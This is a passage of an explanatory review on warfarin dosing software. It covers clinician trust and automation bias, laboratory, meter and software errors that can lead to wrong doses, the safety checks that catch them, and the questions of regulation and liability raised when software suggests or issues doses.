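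People with more experience may have less need for a dosing program. In *Warfarin Patient Self-Management in the US Health Care System* (2026), patients who adjusted their own doses after an out-of-range INR relied mainly on their own experience in 66.6% of cases and on an online dosing tool in 21.6%. Many cited years of experience as a reason for their confidence.

Clinicians also welcome software that saves them work. *A team-based approach to warfarin management in long term care* (Papaioannou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2010) tested a program called MEDeINR in six care homes in Ontario. A nurse entered the INR and recent doses, printed the suggested dose and sent it to a physician, who could order a different one. Twelve of the 21 people surveyed replied. Three-quarters of them said the program reduced their workload, and one said it increased it. Of those who answered a question about confidence,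 80% felt more confident than before. In a focus group, physicians said that staff called them less often and that nurses were less anxious about warfarin.

Saving time can make a program popular even if it gives no dosing advice. Ten health professionals at a hospital clinic used the Brazilian team's software to record consultations for eight months, before the team added dose suggestions. Nine said it substantially reduced consultation time. Nine were satisfied with it, although all ten reported that it froze or failed at least occasionally. Because they were judging only a record-keeping system, their approval is not evidence of trust in the dose suggestions added later.

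Staff are less enthusiastic about a program that adds work. The Brazilian pharmacists had to type in each new patient's history because the software had no link to the medical record, and one described the first appointment as the worst. In Catalonia, family doctors complained of too many alerts and too little time to read them. A heavy workload can make clinicians ignore a warning or accept a dose without checking it, whichever takes less effort.

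### Automation bias

Accepting more suggestions helps patients only if staff still catch the wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows the advice is wrong. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover experiment in which clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The AI made them faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were associated with misleading advice. This affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

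Suppose clinicians make 100 errors in a set of cases when working alone and 80 when working with AI. In 40 of those 80 cases, they would have been right without the AI's bad advice, so the AI prevented 60 errors and caused 40 new ones. There are fewer errors overall, but some patients are worse off because their clinician trusted the program.

All the clinicians interviewed in the experiment denied that the AI had misled them. If that is typical, asking staff whether they rely too much on a program will not reveal the problem. Janhonen and colleagues also describe a study in which automated diagnoses helped readers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) overall, but readers became significantly less accurate when the automated diagnosis was wrong.

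These experiments involved diagnosis, so they cannot show how often automation bias occurs in warfarin dosing. But they suggest that the change in the 1998 trial may have happened because staff stopped looking for bad doses after a few weeks of reasonable ones. A later clinic's high acceptance rate could have the same cause. To find out, researchers would need to measure how staff respond when the suggested dose is wrong, which none of the warfarin trials and audits described so far did.

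### When trust is warranted

Warranted trust means relying on a program where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable. An overall acceptance rate cannot measure this. If two clinics each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and each changes 230 doses, both have an acceptance rate of 77%, but one could have changed all 50 wrong doses and the other none of them.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
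|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions changed | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Good suggestions changed | 185 of 950 | 218 of 950 |
| All suggestions changed | 230 of 1,000 | 230 of 1,000 |

Both clinics accept 77% of suggestions, about the same rate as in New Zealand and Sweden. Clinic A catches nearly all the wrong doses, while clinic B catches hardly more than it would by changing doses at random. A real clinic cannot fill in this table from its records, because it does not know which suggestions were wrong.

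Users' opinions of a tool are an equally uncertain guide to their trust in it. In the American study of self-management, 74.1% of patients rated the online dosing tool useful or very useful, but they relied on it for only about a fifth of their dose changes. Clinicians' opinions can also differ from their behaviour. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (Liu, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), a paper on AI dosing of the antibiotic vancomycin, refers in its title to a gap between what users think of a tool and whether they accept it.

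In the Ontario care homes, confidence rose more clearly than INR control improved. Average time in range increased from 65% to 69%, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). INR tests fell from 4.2 to 3.1 per resident every 30 days, so the program may have let the homes maintain the same control with fewer tests. That would be a benefit, but a third of the staff who answered the question thought testing had increased. Papaioannou and colleagues had also chosen homes that were likely to adopt new methods early, so other homes might be less receptive.

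Trust can also be too low. Dalmau Llorca and colleagues report that an earlier randomised trial of the Catalan tool found modest but significant reductions in strokes and deaths. But some clinicians did not know about the tool or understand it, and others preferred their own calculations. If the trial's result is right, more attention to the tool's alerts might have helped more patients.

### Sepsis, diagnosis and discharge

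Routine warfarin dose changes are unusually well suited to building clinicians' trust in a program. Sepsis treatment (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection), diagnosis and hospital discharge decisions each lack several of the conditions that make warfarin dosing suitable.

| Task | Target | Feedback | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine warfarin dosing | INR within a set range | Next INR, usually within weeks | Change the dose |
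| Treating sepsis | Survival and organ recovery | Measurements within hours, but several treatments act at once | Change treatment, though lost time may be fatal |
| Reading a mammogram | Find cancer without false alarms | Further tests if the patient is recalled, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for years | Easy after a false alarm, harder after a missed cancer |
| Planning discharge | Patient can manage safely at home | A fall or readmission, which the hospital may not hear about | New care plan or return to hospital |

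In sepsis, feedback is faster than with warfarin but much harder to interpret. A doctor may give antibiotics, fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure within the same hour. If the patient's blood pressure improves, any of the three could be the cause, and the patient may still die of organ failure. A program could meet its blood pressure target while giving too much fluid, and staff who saw the improvement might trust the program for the wrong reason.

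A single diagnosis may have a clear right answer, but the clinician often does not learn it. Janhonen and colleagues cite a study of a commercial mammography program that was 45% more likely to give a false positive for a Black patient than for a white one. If the rate were 10% for white patients, it would be 14.5% for Black patients. A radiologist would be unlikely to notice a difference of four or five women in every 100 without counting results by race, so long experience with the program could increase their trust without revealing the fault.

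Discharge decisions depend on facts that may not be in any medical record. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends home physiotherapy for a patient who cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more inside. A warfarin program that has no record of a new antibiotic makes the same kind of mistake, but the next INR will usually reveal it, while no routine test shows that a patient cannot manage the stairs at home.

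Clinicians who trust warfarin software with routine dose changes may not trust it with every warfarin decision. A nurse may have seen a program handle hundreds of small dose changes well but never have seen its advice for an INR of 8. At that level, the patient may be bleeding or need vitamin K, and waiting two weeks to see whether the advice was right could be fatal.

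## How automated dosing goes wrong and which checks catch it

A dosing program can calculate correctly and still lead to a dangerous dose if the INR, the dose on record or the printed instructions are wrong. Many of these errors are hard to notice because the numbers on the screen look ordinary.

### Missing tests and laboratory errors

Software that suggests a dose after each blood test cannot help a patient who isn't tested. RNZCGP's *HDC decision*, from New Zealand's college of general practitioners, describes a woman who died of bleeding in the skull with an INR of over 10. Her previous INR test was 18 months earlier. In that time, three practitioners had given her five repeat prescriptions for warfarin and ordered four other blood tests without adding an INR. A list of patients overdue for an INR test would catch this, as would a rule against renewing warfarin prescriptions without a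 recent INR.

A laboratory can also report the wrong INR for every patient at once. In June 2001, St Agnes Medical Center in Philadelphia began using a new reagent without verifying its sensitivity index, the exponent in the INR formula. CDC's *Adverse Events and Deaths Associated With Laboratory Errors at a Hospital* (2001) reports that the laboratory measured prothrombin times correctly but converted them to INRs with the wrong index. The laboratory issued 2,146 falsely low INRs over about seven weeks, and some physicians raised warfarin doses in response.

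*Lab error kills two patients* reports that 932 patients received incorrect results and almost 100 received incorrect doses. The hospital discovered the error only after a patient raised a question. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC Asks for Review After Blood Error* reports that the city's medical examiner ruled that two people died as a result.

An invented case shows why a dosing program would not reveal such an error. Suppose the index should be 1.7 but the laboratory uses 1.0. A patient whose prothrombin time is 1.7 times normal has a true INR of 2.5, but the laboratory reports 1.7. The next table, with tests two weeks apart, applies the threshold rules to the reported INR and estimates the effect of each dose change with the modified Hillingdon formula.

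| Test | True INR | Reported INR | Change to the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | +10% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.9 | +10% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | None |

By the third test, the patient is over-treated, but the record shows a low INR that the program then corrected. Time in range would also look good, because it is calculated from the same false results.

CDC advised laboratories to confirm the index for each instrument and batch of reagent with the package insert or the manufacturer. Ten years later, *INR practice gaps found in Q-Probes* (Lusky, 2011) reported that some surveyed laboratories still did not check that the index in their calculation matched the reagent in use. CDC also wanted physicians to see the prothrombin time alongside the INR. This helps only if a person looks at both, because none of the dosing rules described so far uses the prothrombin time.

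A clinic can detect a faulty INR test by tracking its average INR each week. If it does 20 tests a week and its patients' INRs have a standard deviation of 0.7, the weekly average would usually stay within about 0.3 of its normal value, so a fall of 0.8 would stand out in the first week. Although a single low INR suggests missed tablets, low INRs across the whole clinic suggest a fault in the test.

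### Faulty meters and strips

Finger-prick meters have given some INR results that were too high and others that were too low. INRatio, a meter for clinics and home use, sometimes gave results that were too low. In 2014, its manufacturer, Alere, recalled a type of professional test strip after nine reports of serious harm, three of which described bleeding associated with deaths. The Hospitalist reports that the strips' results were 3.1 to 12.2 INR units lower than the laboratory's.

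That December, Alere told health professionals not to use the system for patients with certain medical conditions, according to an FDA record. The Australian regulator's notice, *Alere INRatio PT/INR monitor system* (TGA, 2016), explains that changes to the software and instructions did not adequately fix the problem. Alere then withdrew the product. FDA's *Alere Recalls INRatio® and INRatio2® PT/INR Monitoring System* (2016) lists 236,345 recalled monitors in the United States.

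CoaguChek strips had the opposite fault in 2018. Roche Diagnostics had recalibrated them to a new international standard, and some then gave falsely high INRs. A clinician who trusted such a result might lower the dose or stop warfarin, leaving the patient at risk of a clot. The FDA received about 90 reports, plus two of serious injuries involving strokes. Roche recalled more than 1.1 million packages and went back to the previous standard for the replacement strips.

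Roche Diagnostics' *Update on CoaguChek XS PT Test Strips* explains that, before the recall, the company had told users to confirm any result above 4.5 by another method. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, gave the same limit in *Medical Device Alerts issued in October 2018* (2018).

Repeating high results would catch the CoaguChek error but not the INRatio one. INRatio gave some patients an apparently normal result when their true INR was dangerously high, so nobody would have had a reason to repeat the test. The American clinic that checked every out-of-range finger-prick result with a test on blood from a vein would have missed these patients too.

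Routine comparison with a laboratory test catches falsely normal meter results. The FDA advised this check for INRatio users until they changed meters. The INRatio's fault depended partly on the patient's medical condition, so testing the meter on one healthy volunteer would not be enough. Each patient needs a comparison at the start and again after a major change in health.

### Wrong entries and out-of-date doses

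In *INRstar CDSS*, inVita Intelligence lists ten risks that the safeguards in its British dosing program, INRstar, reduce but do not remove. In one scenario, a user enters an INR of 2.2 as 1.2, and the program suggests a higher dose for a patient who needs no change. The program has no default INR, so the user must pick a value from a list and confirm it. The company recommends importing results directly from the meter where possible. This prevents entry errors, but the program would also import a wrong result from a faulty meter.

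An out-of-date dose is harder to spot. In another scenario, INRstar has a dose of 4 mg a day on record, but a hospital has since sent the patient home on 2 mg. Today's INR is in range, so a program that leaves the recorded dose unchanged will issue an instruction to take 4 mg, which doubles the patient's actual dose but appears on screen as no change.

INRstar displays the last six doses and requires the user to tick a box confirming the recorded dose. The tick box works only if the user first asks the patient what dose they are taking. Price, in *Anticoagulant monitoring and dosing*, lists incomplete or unclear hospital discharge information among the causes of warfarin incidents, so the clinic may not have a letter that gives the new dose.

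### What the program does not know about the patient

The woman in the earlier example should take 35 mg a week but forgot two 5 mg tablets before a test that gave an INR of 1.7. Suppose her INR is 2.5 when she takes every tablet. The next table shows the estimated results if staff follow each rule and she then takes every tablet.

| Rule | New weekly dose | INR when she takes every tablet |
|---|---|---|
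| Threshold rules | 38.5 mg | 3.1 |
| Modified Hillingdon formula | 41.1 mg | 3.7 |
| Frederiksberg rule | 41.8 mg | 3.8 |

The threshold rules cause the least harm because they change the dose by only 10%, but repeated errors add up. If she forgets two tablets again and the next INR is also low, another 10% increase brings the dose to about 42 mg a week. Once a relative starts filling her pill box, her INR would rise to about 3.9. The right response to the first low result was to leave the dose at 35 mg, help her remember her tablets and repeat the test early.

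A new antibiotic can be dangerous even when the INR is in range. If a patient started metronidazole yesterday and has an INR of 2.5 today, the threshold rules call for no change, whereas UW Health's protocol calls for a 30% cut. The Hillingdon formula gives a 30% cut for an INR of about 4.9, which is a rough guide to how high the INR could go if the dose isn't changed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a London hospital noticed more high INRs among its warfarin patients. MHRA's *Warfarin and other anticoagulants* reports that most of the patients with high INRs had suspected or confirmed infection, while others had recently taken antibiotics.

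Staff may also fail to recognise an interaction. Patient Safety Learning's *Coroner advises NHS England to warn prescribers* describes the death of Susan Gladstone, who bled into the brain 19 days after her first prescription for the painkiller tramadol. The inquest blamed a "generally unknown interaction" with warfarin. A program that checks new medicines against a list would miss any interaction not on the list. An INR test within a week of starting any new medicine could still show the effect, but a stable patient tested every four weeks might go 19 days without one.

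The INR alone is not enough to decide whether a patient who is bleeding or due for surgery should keep taking warfarin. A patient with black stools and an INR of 2.4 may have a bleeding stomach, and another with the same INR and an operation on Friday may need to stop warfarin days beforehand. Under the threshold rules, both would continue as before.

A doctor who receives only the INR has the same gap in knowledge, so human review adds little unless someone passes on the other relevant facts. In *John Parry* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), a report on a death in July 2023, a coroner warned that doctors asked to dose warfarin check only the laboratory's INR and rely on the nurse for everything else. *Risico's en gebrekkige afstemming in de trombosezorg* (2010), a report by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, found that anticoagulation clinics did not always have enough information to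 decide whether to change a dose, but could not show that this poor coordination had put patients at greater risk.

### Patients outside the algorithm's scope

A maintenance algorithm can cause a serious overdose in someone who has just started warfarin. Suppose a patient starts on 10 mg a day and has an INR of 1.4 on day three. The INR is low because warfarin has not yet taken full effect, but the threshold rules would raise the dose to 11.5 mg a day. That is more than twice what the patient needs if their stable dose is 5 mg a day.

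INRstar displays a warning if a user applies a maintenance algorithm to a patient who started warfarin less than 28 days ago or has fewer than four treatments on record. It also takes a new patient off its starting protocol if the INR rises above 5, and the user must then choose the doses. inVita Intelligence's *INRstar®: Instructions for Use* limits the software to adults. Starting-dose formulas can also fail in populations unlike the one that supplied their data, so an age limit alone does not make a program suitable.

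Some patients respond so unusually to warfarin that routine dose adjustments do not work. Lacey Heath, who was 34 and had warfarin resistance, died in February 2025 from a clot on her artificial aortic valve while her anticoagulation was too weak. Her clinical team had struggled to find a drug regimen that worked, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Escalation pathways for complex anticoagulation introduced after patient death*. The hospital trust later introduced routes for referring complex cases to specialists. The case does not show a software failure, but it does show that patients whose INR stays low despite repeated dose increases need referral to a specialist, as well as those with high INRs.

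### Software faults, settings and printed instructions

Public accounts of faults in dosing programs are harder to find than meter recalls, perhaps partly because faults are under-reported. In *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, the MHRA reminds staff that medical software is likely to count as a medical device and asks them to report dosing errors that involve it.

A fault in Vision+ Anticoagulation Manager, a British program, could remove days from a patient's printed dosing schedule if a user enlarged the text on the screen. It did not affect the dose calculation. The example printout in Cegedim Healthcare's *Clinical Safety Issue* (2019) lists doses for Thursday to Tuesday but leaves out Wednesday. The company promised a fix and told users not to change the text size in the meantime.

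If a dosing schedule omits a day, a patient on equal daily doses who took nothing that day would miss about 14% of the weekly dose. The next INR would probably be low, and a program with the full dose on record would suggest an increase, just as it would after missed tablets. Staff can catch the error before handing over the schedule by counting the days and comparing the total dose with the recorded weekly dose.

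Updates can change doses even when the software works as intended. According to INRstar's help pages, older versions did not round doses when the INR was in range, but a later version did for clinics that had chosen the rounding setting. Some patients whose INR was in range therefore got a different dose. The program does not round doses below 3 mg a day to the nearest 0.5 mg, because the change would be proportionally too large. Rounding 1.2 mg down to 1 mg would be a 17% cut, whereas rounding 3.2 mg to 3 mg is a 6% cut. After an update, a clinic can run a set of invented patients through the program and compare the doses with those from the old version.

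A single changed setting can affect every patient in an organisation. In an INRstar scenario, an untrained user sets a 10% dose reduction for INRs above 5 at all the organisation's clinics. By the Hillingdon formula, a 10% cut would lower an INR of 8 only to about 6.4. INRstar lets only the organisation's clinical lead change these settings, and the company advises having just one clinical lead.

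A hospital patient may not receive the right dose even when it is on record. AHRQ PSNet's *Crossed Coverage*, an American patient-safety case, describes a hospital where missed and extra doses were still the most common errors with anticoagulants after years of computerised ordering. CHFT's *New alert in EPR for warfarin from Tuesday 16 January* describes an alert that an English hospital trust added for patients who usually take warfarin and may need a dose prescribed that day.

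### Staff who stop checking, and staff out of practice

Many of these safeguards depend on someone reading the screen before clicking "confirm". inVita Intelligence asks users four times in one document to regard confirmation messages as a safety feature "rather than a nuisance", which suggests that many users find them annoying. If nearly every message concerns a correct entry, staff have little reason to read the next one carefully, which makes automation bias more likely. Staff would probably take the messages more seriously if they appeared only for unusual results.

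Staff can also introduce errors when they override a dose. In an INRstar scenario, a user means to enter 2.5 mg a day but enters 5 mg. The program asks for confirmation of any override above 20%, but the user who made the mistake is the one who confirms it, and a second person is more likely to notice the error.

Checks can also be delayed when responsibility is split between staff. MDDUS's *Warfarin dosing error* (2007), a case study from a medical defence organisation, describes an abnormal blood result that was checked late because it went to a nurse who had not taken the sample. Naming one person each day to deal with all results would prevent this.

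Software may also weaken the skill that staff need when it gives no dose. DAWN AC produced no dose on 5.7% of occasions in its largest trial. At that rate, a nurse who handles 20 tests a week would choose about one dose a week alone, probably for a difficult patient. INRstar returns new patients to manual dosing when their INR is already dangerously high. The pharmacists in the New Zealand audit were new to warfarin, so they had no earlier skill to rely on.

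None of the trials and audits described so far tested whether staff become worse at dosing by hand after years of using software, but the concern is plausible. Poor skills can harm patients whether or not staff use a computer. A 2006 British risk assessment, summarised by the University of Leeds, found that inadequate competence among staff who prescribed and monitored anticoagulants had contributed to patient harm. Regularly dosing invented cases without the program's suggestion would keep staff in practice and show who needs help.

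### A procedure for safe use

The following procedure combines the manufacturers' and regulators' advice with limits from the dosing rules and trials.

1. **Choose suitable patients.** Use a maintenance algorithm only for adults on a settled dose. Staff should dose anyone who is bleeding, preparing for an operation or in the first 28 days of treatment under a separate protocol.
2. **Question the patient before each dose.** Ask which tablets the patient took in the past week, and compare the answer with the record. Ask about new or stopped medicines, bleeding, illness, changes in diet, hospital stays and planned procedures. The form should have no default answers.
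3. **Refer unusual results to a second person.** Reasonable limits are an INR below 1.5 or above 5, a dose change of more than 20%, or three results in a row on the same side of the range. A patient with a mechanical valve and a range of 2.5 to 3.5 needs a higher lower limit.
4. **Check the blood test.** Compare each patient's meter result with a laboratory result at the start and at intervals afterwards. Investigate any difference of more than 0.5, and track the clinic's average INR each week.
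5. **Audit the results.** Calculate TTR every few months, but review every INR above 5 individually.
6. **Prepare for an outage.** Keep a current list, outside the program, of each patient's target range, dose, recent INRs and next test date, together with a printed dosing table.

Step 3 follows the same principle as an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. *New Sentinel Event Alert addresses blood thinners* reports that the alert recommends standard dose limits, with a doctor confirming exceptions. But limits catch only errors that produce unusual numbers. The next table applies the limits in step 3 to seven of the failures described above, using the threshold rules for the dose.

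| Failure | What the reviewer sees | Referred? | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uses the wrong index | INR 1.7, dose up 10% | No | Weekly average INR |
| Meter reads 2.5, laboratory would give 5.6 | INR 2.5, no change | No | Laboratory comparison |
| Strip reads 5.5, laboratory would give 4.2 | INR 5.5, warfarin stopped | Yes | Repeat test |
| User enters 1.2 instead of 2.2 | INR 1.2, dose up 15% | Yes | Second person compares the entry with the result |
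| Patient missed two tablets | INR 1.7, dose up 10% | No | Question about tablets |
| Hospital halved the dose | INR in range, no change | No | Question about current dose |
| Patient started an antibiotic | INR 2.5, no change | No | Question about medicines |

The limits miss five of the seven examples. The examples were chosen, so this count does not estimate how often limits fail in practice. Tighter limits would not solve the problem, because a clinic would have to refer patients with normal INRs and unchanged doses, which means nearly everyone. The 20% limit would never apply to the threshold rules, which change doses by at most 15%, so it is useful mainly for overrides and for programs that make larger changes.

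The audit in step 5 needs to review cases individually because extreme INRs are rare. A clinic that tests 100 patients every four weeks does about 1,300 tests a year. If 1% of the results are above 5, the clinic will see 13 a year, and an increase to 20 the next year could easily be due to chance. Reviewing each case can find a missed antibiotic or an out-of-date dose long before the yearly total shows a problem.

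### Which checks researchers have tested

Researchers have mostly tested these checks as part of a whole system. The results of Poller's 2008 trial and the Aalborg trial are reassuring about software and safeguards together, but they cannot show which safeguard prevented harm, or whether any did.

The printed table in step 6 has better support, from the Canadian trial of a one-step rule. But staff in that trial already knew the rule, so a clinic that uses its table only once a year may do worse.

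The evidence for INRstar's safeguards is weaker. inVita Intelligence rates all ten risks as high before its controls and medium afterwards, but doesn't report how often users made each mistake or how many mistakes the controls stopped. Because the ratings are identical for all ten, they look more like expert judgement than measurement.

Some checks hardly need a trial. For example, using the wrong sensitivity index is an arithmetic error, and looking up the right one corrects it. A clinic could test its questions, limits and confirmation messages with a small exercise of its own. A colleague would plant 20 errors, such as an old dose or an unrecorded antibiotic, among 200 invented cases in a training copy of the software and count how many the staff caught. If they caught 12, the clinic could see from the other eight which kinds of error its review misses.

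## Who approves the dose and who is responsible for it

Most of the checks against dosing errors need a person. In most warfarin services this is a nurse, pharmacist or doctor who sees the suggested dose before the patient does. Some home-testing services work differently, and in one trial a website gave patients their dose as soon as they entered an INR. How a service approves doses also affects who takes the blame when a dose does harm.

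### Staff who confirm each dose

Clinics that use INRstar or AuriculA practise computer-assisted dosing, because staff can change the dose before the patient receives it. The Danish trial by Rasmussen and colleagues is harder to classify. Its program, CoaguTel, automatically received INRs from the hospital laboratory and suggested a dose and a date for the next test. Rasmussen and colleagues do not explain whether a doctor approved each dose, yet they conclude that such software could remove the need for doctors to manage warfarin. The trial cannot support that conclusion if doctors were approving the doses.

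At Dutch anticoagulation clinics, software has reduced the clinician's role in dosing but not eliminated it. TRODIS, a program that dates from 1973, suggested a dose in about 60% of cases, and doctors overruled a quarter of those suggestions, so the clinics used the program's dose in about 45% of all cases. In 2020, clinics at three Dutch centres used a newer algorithm that suggested a dose in about 96% of cases, and patients' time in range was no worse than the year before. Staff could still reject a suggestion, but most of their work had become checking doses rather than working them out.

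### Pharmacists with delegated authority

A pharmacist with delegated authority can approve a warfarin dose without asking a doctor each time. Pharmacists at four family health teams in Ontario and 40 community pharmacies in Nova Scotia worked this way with INR Online, measuring the INR themselves with a finger-prick meter. Nurses also took part at three of the Ontario sites. A clinician, not necessarily a doctor, saw the dose before the patient did.

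*The quality of pharmacist-led community warfarin management across 2 provinces in Canada* reports that 963 patients with atrial fibrillation spent an average of 74.2% of the time in INR range in 2019. The average was 73.0% for the Ontario teams, which had other clinicians close at hand, and 74.6% for the pharmacies, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.28). INR control in these patients did not seem to depend on having a doctor on site.

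The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the software or the pharmacists contributed. Earlier Canadian studies found times in range of about 55% to 68%, but they calculated the figure in different ways and covered different patients. The patients who stayed on warfarin were probably also easier to manage, because public drug plans in both provinces generally require patients with atrial fibrillation to try warfarin before a newer drug, and those who do badly may switch. The investigators also wanted to compare bleeding and hospital admissions, but staff had recorded these too inconsistently.

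The investigators consider entry errors unlikely, because trained staff would notice an unreasonable dose. Yet before the analysis they had to remove INRs of 0, which the program had stored although no patient can have one. The zeros may have been placeholders for missing tests.

### Home testing with a clinician in charge

Patients who test at home do not always choose their own dose. *Gebruikershandleiding Tropaz app*, the Dutch hospital Elkerliek's guide to its app for anticoagulant patients, distinguishes "self-testers", who measure their own INR and get their dose from the clinic, from "self-dosers".

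In *Supervised Patient Self-Testing of Warfarin Therapy Using an Online System* (Bereznicki, Jackson and Peterson, 2013), Australian patients who had taken warfarin for at least six months had two training sessions, then tested themselves once a week for up to three months. Physicians supervised them through a website. The patients' time in range during self-testing was 75.9%.

In the United States, payment rules also assume that a clinician is involved. The insurer Aetna's policy *Prothrombin Time (INR) Home Testing Devices* makes the doctor who prescribes a home meter responsible for training the patient and managing treatment afterwards. The billing code for this work requires a review of each INR, so a clinic that left routine results entirely to software would not meet the requirement.

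### Home testing with a dose straight from the software

In *Randomized controlled trial of supervised patient self-testing of warfarin therapy* (Ryan et al., 2009), patients entered their INR and other information into a website, which immediately gave them a dose and a date for their next test. No clinician could have reviewed the dose before it appeared, so dosing was fully automated, at least for routine results. "Supervised" in the title means that professionals oversaw the treatment. The published summary does not list the results that the system referred to these professionals.

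Each patient was to spend six months with the website and six months with an anticoagulation clinic, where a pharmacist or physician chose the dose. Of the 162 patients who enrolled, 132 completed both periods. Their median time in range was 74% with the website and 58.6% with the clinic (P < 0.001), a difference of about four weeks in every six months.

An earlier study, *Direct-to-patient expert system and home INR monitoring improves control of oral anticoagulation* (2008), followed 60 patients who moved from a clinic to a similar website. Their average time in range rose from 63% to 74.4% (95% confidence interval for the gain 5.5 to 17.3 points). A supervising physician reviewed the patients' information every day, which could catch a bad dose soon after the patient saw it but is not the same as approving the dose beforehand. No patient had a bleed or a clot, but this is weak evidence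 of safety because, by a standard rule of thumb, no events among 60 people is consistent with a true risk of up to 5%.

The home testers had their own meters as well as the software, so these gains are not clear evidence for letting software dose alone. Ryan and colleagues note that more frequent testing can improve results, and patients in the clinic period could go four to six weeks between tests. Rasmussen and colleagues describe another study that helps separate the effect of frequent testing from that of the software. Its patients tested at home twice a week and reported their INRs online, and five doctors worked out the doses without an algorithm and replied within four hours. Those patients were in range 80% of the time, compared with 73% at an anticoagulation clinic.

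| Home-testing study | How patients got their dose | Time in range at home | Time in range at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | From the website, instantly | 74% | 58.6% |
| 60-patient study | From the website, with daily review by a physician | 74.4% | 63% |
| Online study with five doctors | From a doctor, within four hours | 80% | 73% |

The highest figure for home testing comes from the study in which doctors chose the doses. This suggests that home testing can produce much of the gain whoever sets the dose. The studies had different patients, so the table does not show that doctors dose better than software. A fairer test of the software would give every patient a home meter and randomise only whether a doctor or the software chooses the dose.

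The patients in Ryan's trial were also unusual. Their average age was 58.7, compared with about 78 for the Canadian patients, and all had to use a meter and a website. Nearly a fifth did not complete both periods of the trial.

Similar systems have since entered ordinary care. *Effective and Safe Management of Oral Anticoagulation Therapy* (Ferrando and Mira, 2015) describes a hospital web portal in Valencia through which patients could manage their treatment from home. In Britain, Inhealthcare offers the National Health Service (NHS) a service in which the patient's meter sends each reading to an app. The reading then goes to dosing software such as DAWN, and the patient automatically receives a message with the next dose and test date. Results outside set limits can trigger an alert to NHS staff. This description fits either computer-assisted or fully automated dosing, because a message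 can go out automatically whether or not a nurse has approved the dose.

No service described here is known to issue every dose without a clinician's involvement. The website in Ryan's trial came closest, with software giving patients doses directly while professionals supervised. Self-management is a separate case. *Anticoagulant Self-Management using near Patient Testing and Decision Support Software* (Harper and Pollock, 2008) reported better INR control when patients on long-term warfarin managed themselves with the help of a website.

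### What the device rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of the advice so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each software function against these conditions.

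A program that shows a nurse the threshold rule behind a 10% dose increase has a good case for exemption. The case is weaker for a program with secret formulas, such as INR Online, or for a learned model that gives only a dose. A website that sends doses to patients does not qualify, because it does not advise a professional. American law therefore treats computer-assisted and fully automated dosing as different kinds of product, even if the calculation is the same.

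Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong warfarin dose can cause either, so on a literal reading dosing software belongs in class IIb or III, even if a nurse confirms every dose. Manufacturers of software in any of these classes need an assessment by an outside body.

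The EU's AI Act counts an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs that assessment. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably excludes a threshold table but covers a learned model. Developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay alert to automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

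*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that NHS guidance on AI in England requires a health professional to take the final decision, and warns that this professional may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support. The paper also gives a commercial reason for keeping a clinician in the process, since software sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and at lower cost than software sold to make diagnoses. Clinicians may therefore be asked to confirm the dose because of the approval process, and not because anyone has shown that it makes patients safer.

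### Software that may act without confirmation

The FDA has allowed software to change a drug dose without a person approving each change. In 2016, it approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The pump's software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background flow of insulin every few minutes, although the patient still has to enter meals.

Warfarin dosing has as clear a target as insulin dosing, but the feedback is slower. If an automatic pump gives slightly too much insulin, the sensor detects the falling glucose and the software can cut the flow within minutes. A patient on too much warfarin may not have another INR test for weeks. The approval of an automatic insulin pump is therefore a precedent for automated dosing in principle, but it provides little evidence about the safety of a warfarin program with monthly tests.

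In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Renewing a prescription is easier than choosing a new dose because it repeats an earlier decision. But renewing warfarin can be dangerous if nobody has tested the patient's INR recently, as in the New Zealand case where a patient died after five repeat prescriptions.

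Systems that change their own behaviour after approval are harder to regulate. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), James Hennessy, a lawyer who works with health companies, warns that an AI agent that refines its approach as it goes might work quite differently by July if the FDA approves it in January. Most warfarin programs do not raise this problem. INR Online updates its estimates for each patient, but a program can do that with fixed rules, which a regulator can test once and retest when the company changes them.

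### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk absorbing legal liability for software, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. The clinician who accepts or overrides a suggestion had no part in designing the software and may not know which patients it works poorly for, but is still held responsible for the result.

Their argument depends on how compensation claims work in England. A harmed patient can sue the clinician for negligence, and the clinician's employer then has to pay because it is liable for its employees' negligence. Patients' lawyers like this route because it needs less evidence than the alternatives and the employer has the money to pay. A patient who sued the software company instead would usually have to prove that the product was defective, which requires expensive experts and may be nearly impossible if the model is opaque.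 The clinician could ask the company to share the cost, but would have the same difficulty proving a defect, and the company's contract may rule out such claims.

Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a driver whose car steers itself. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. The driver would probably still be liable under a fault-based system like Britain's.

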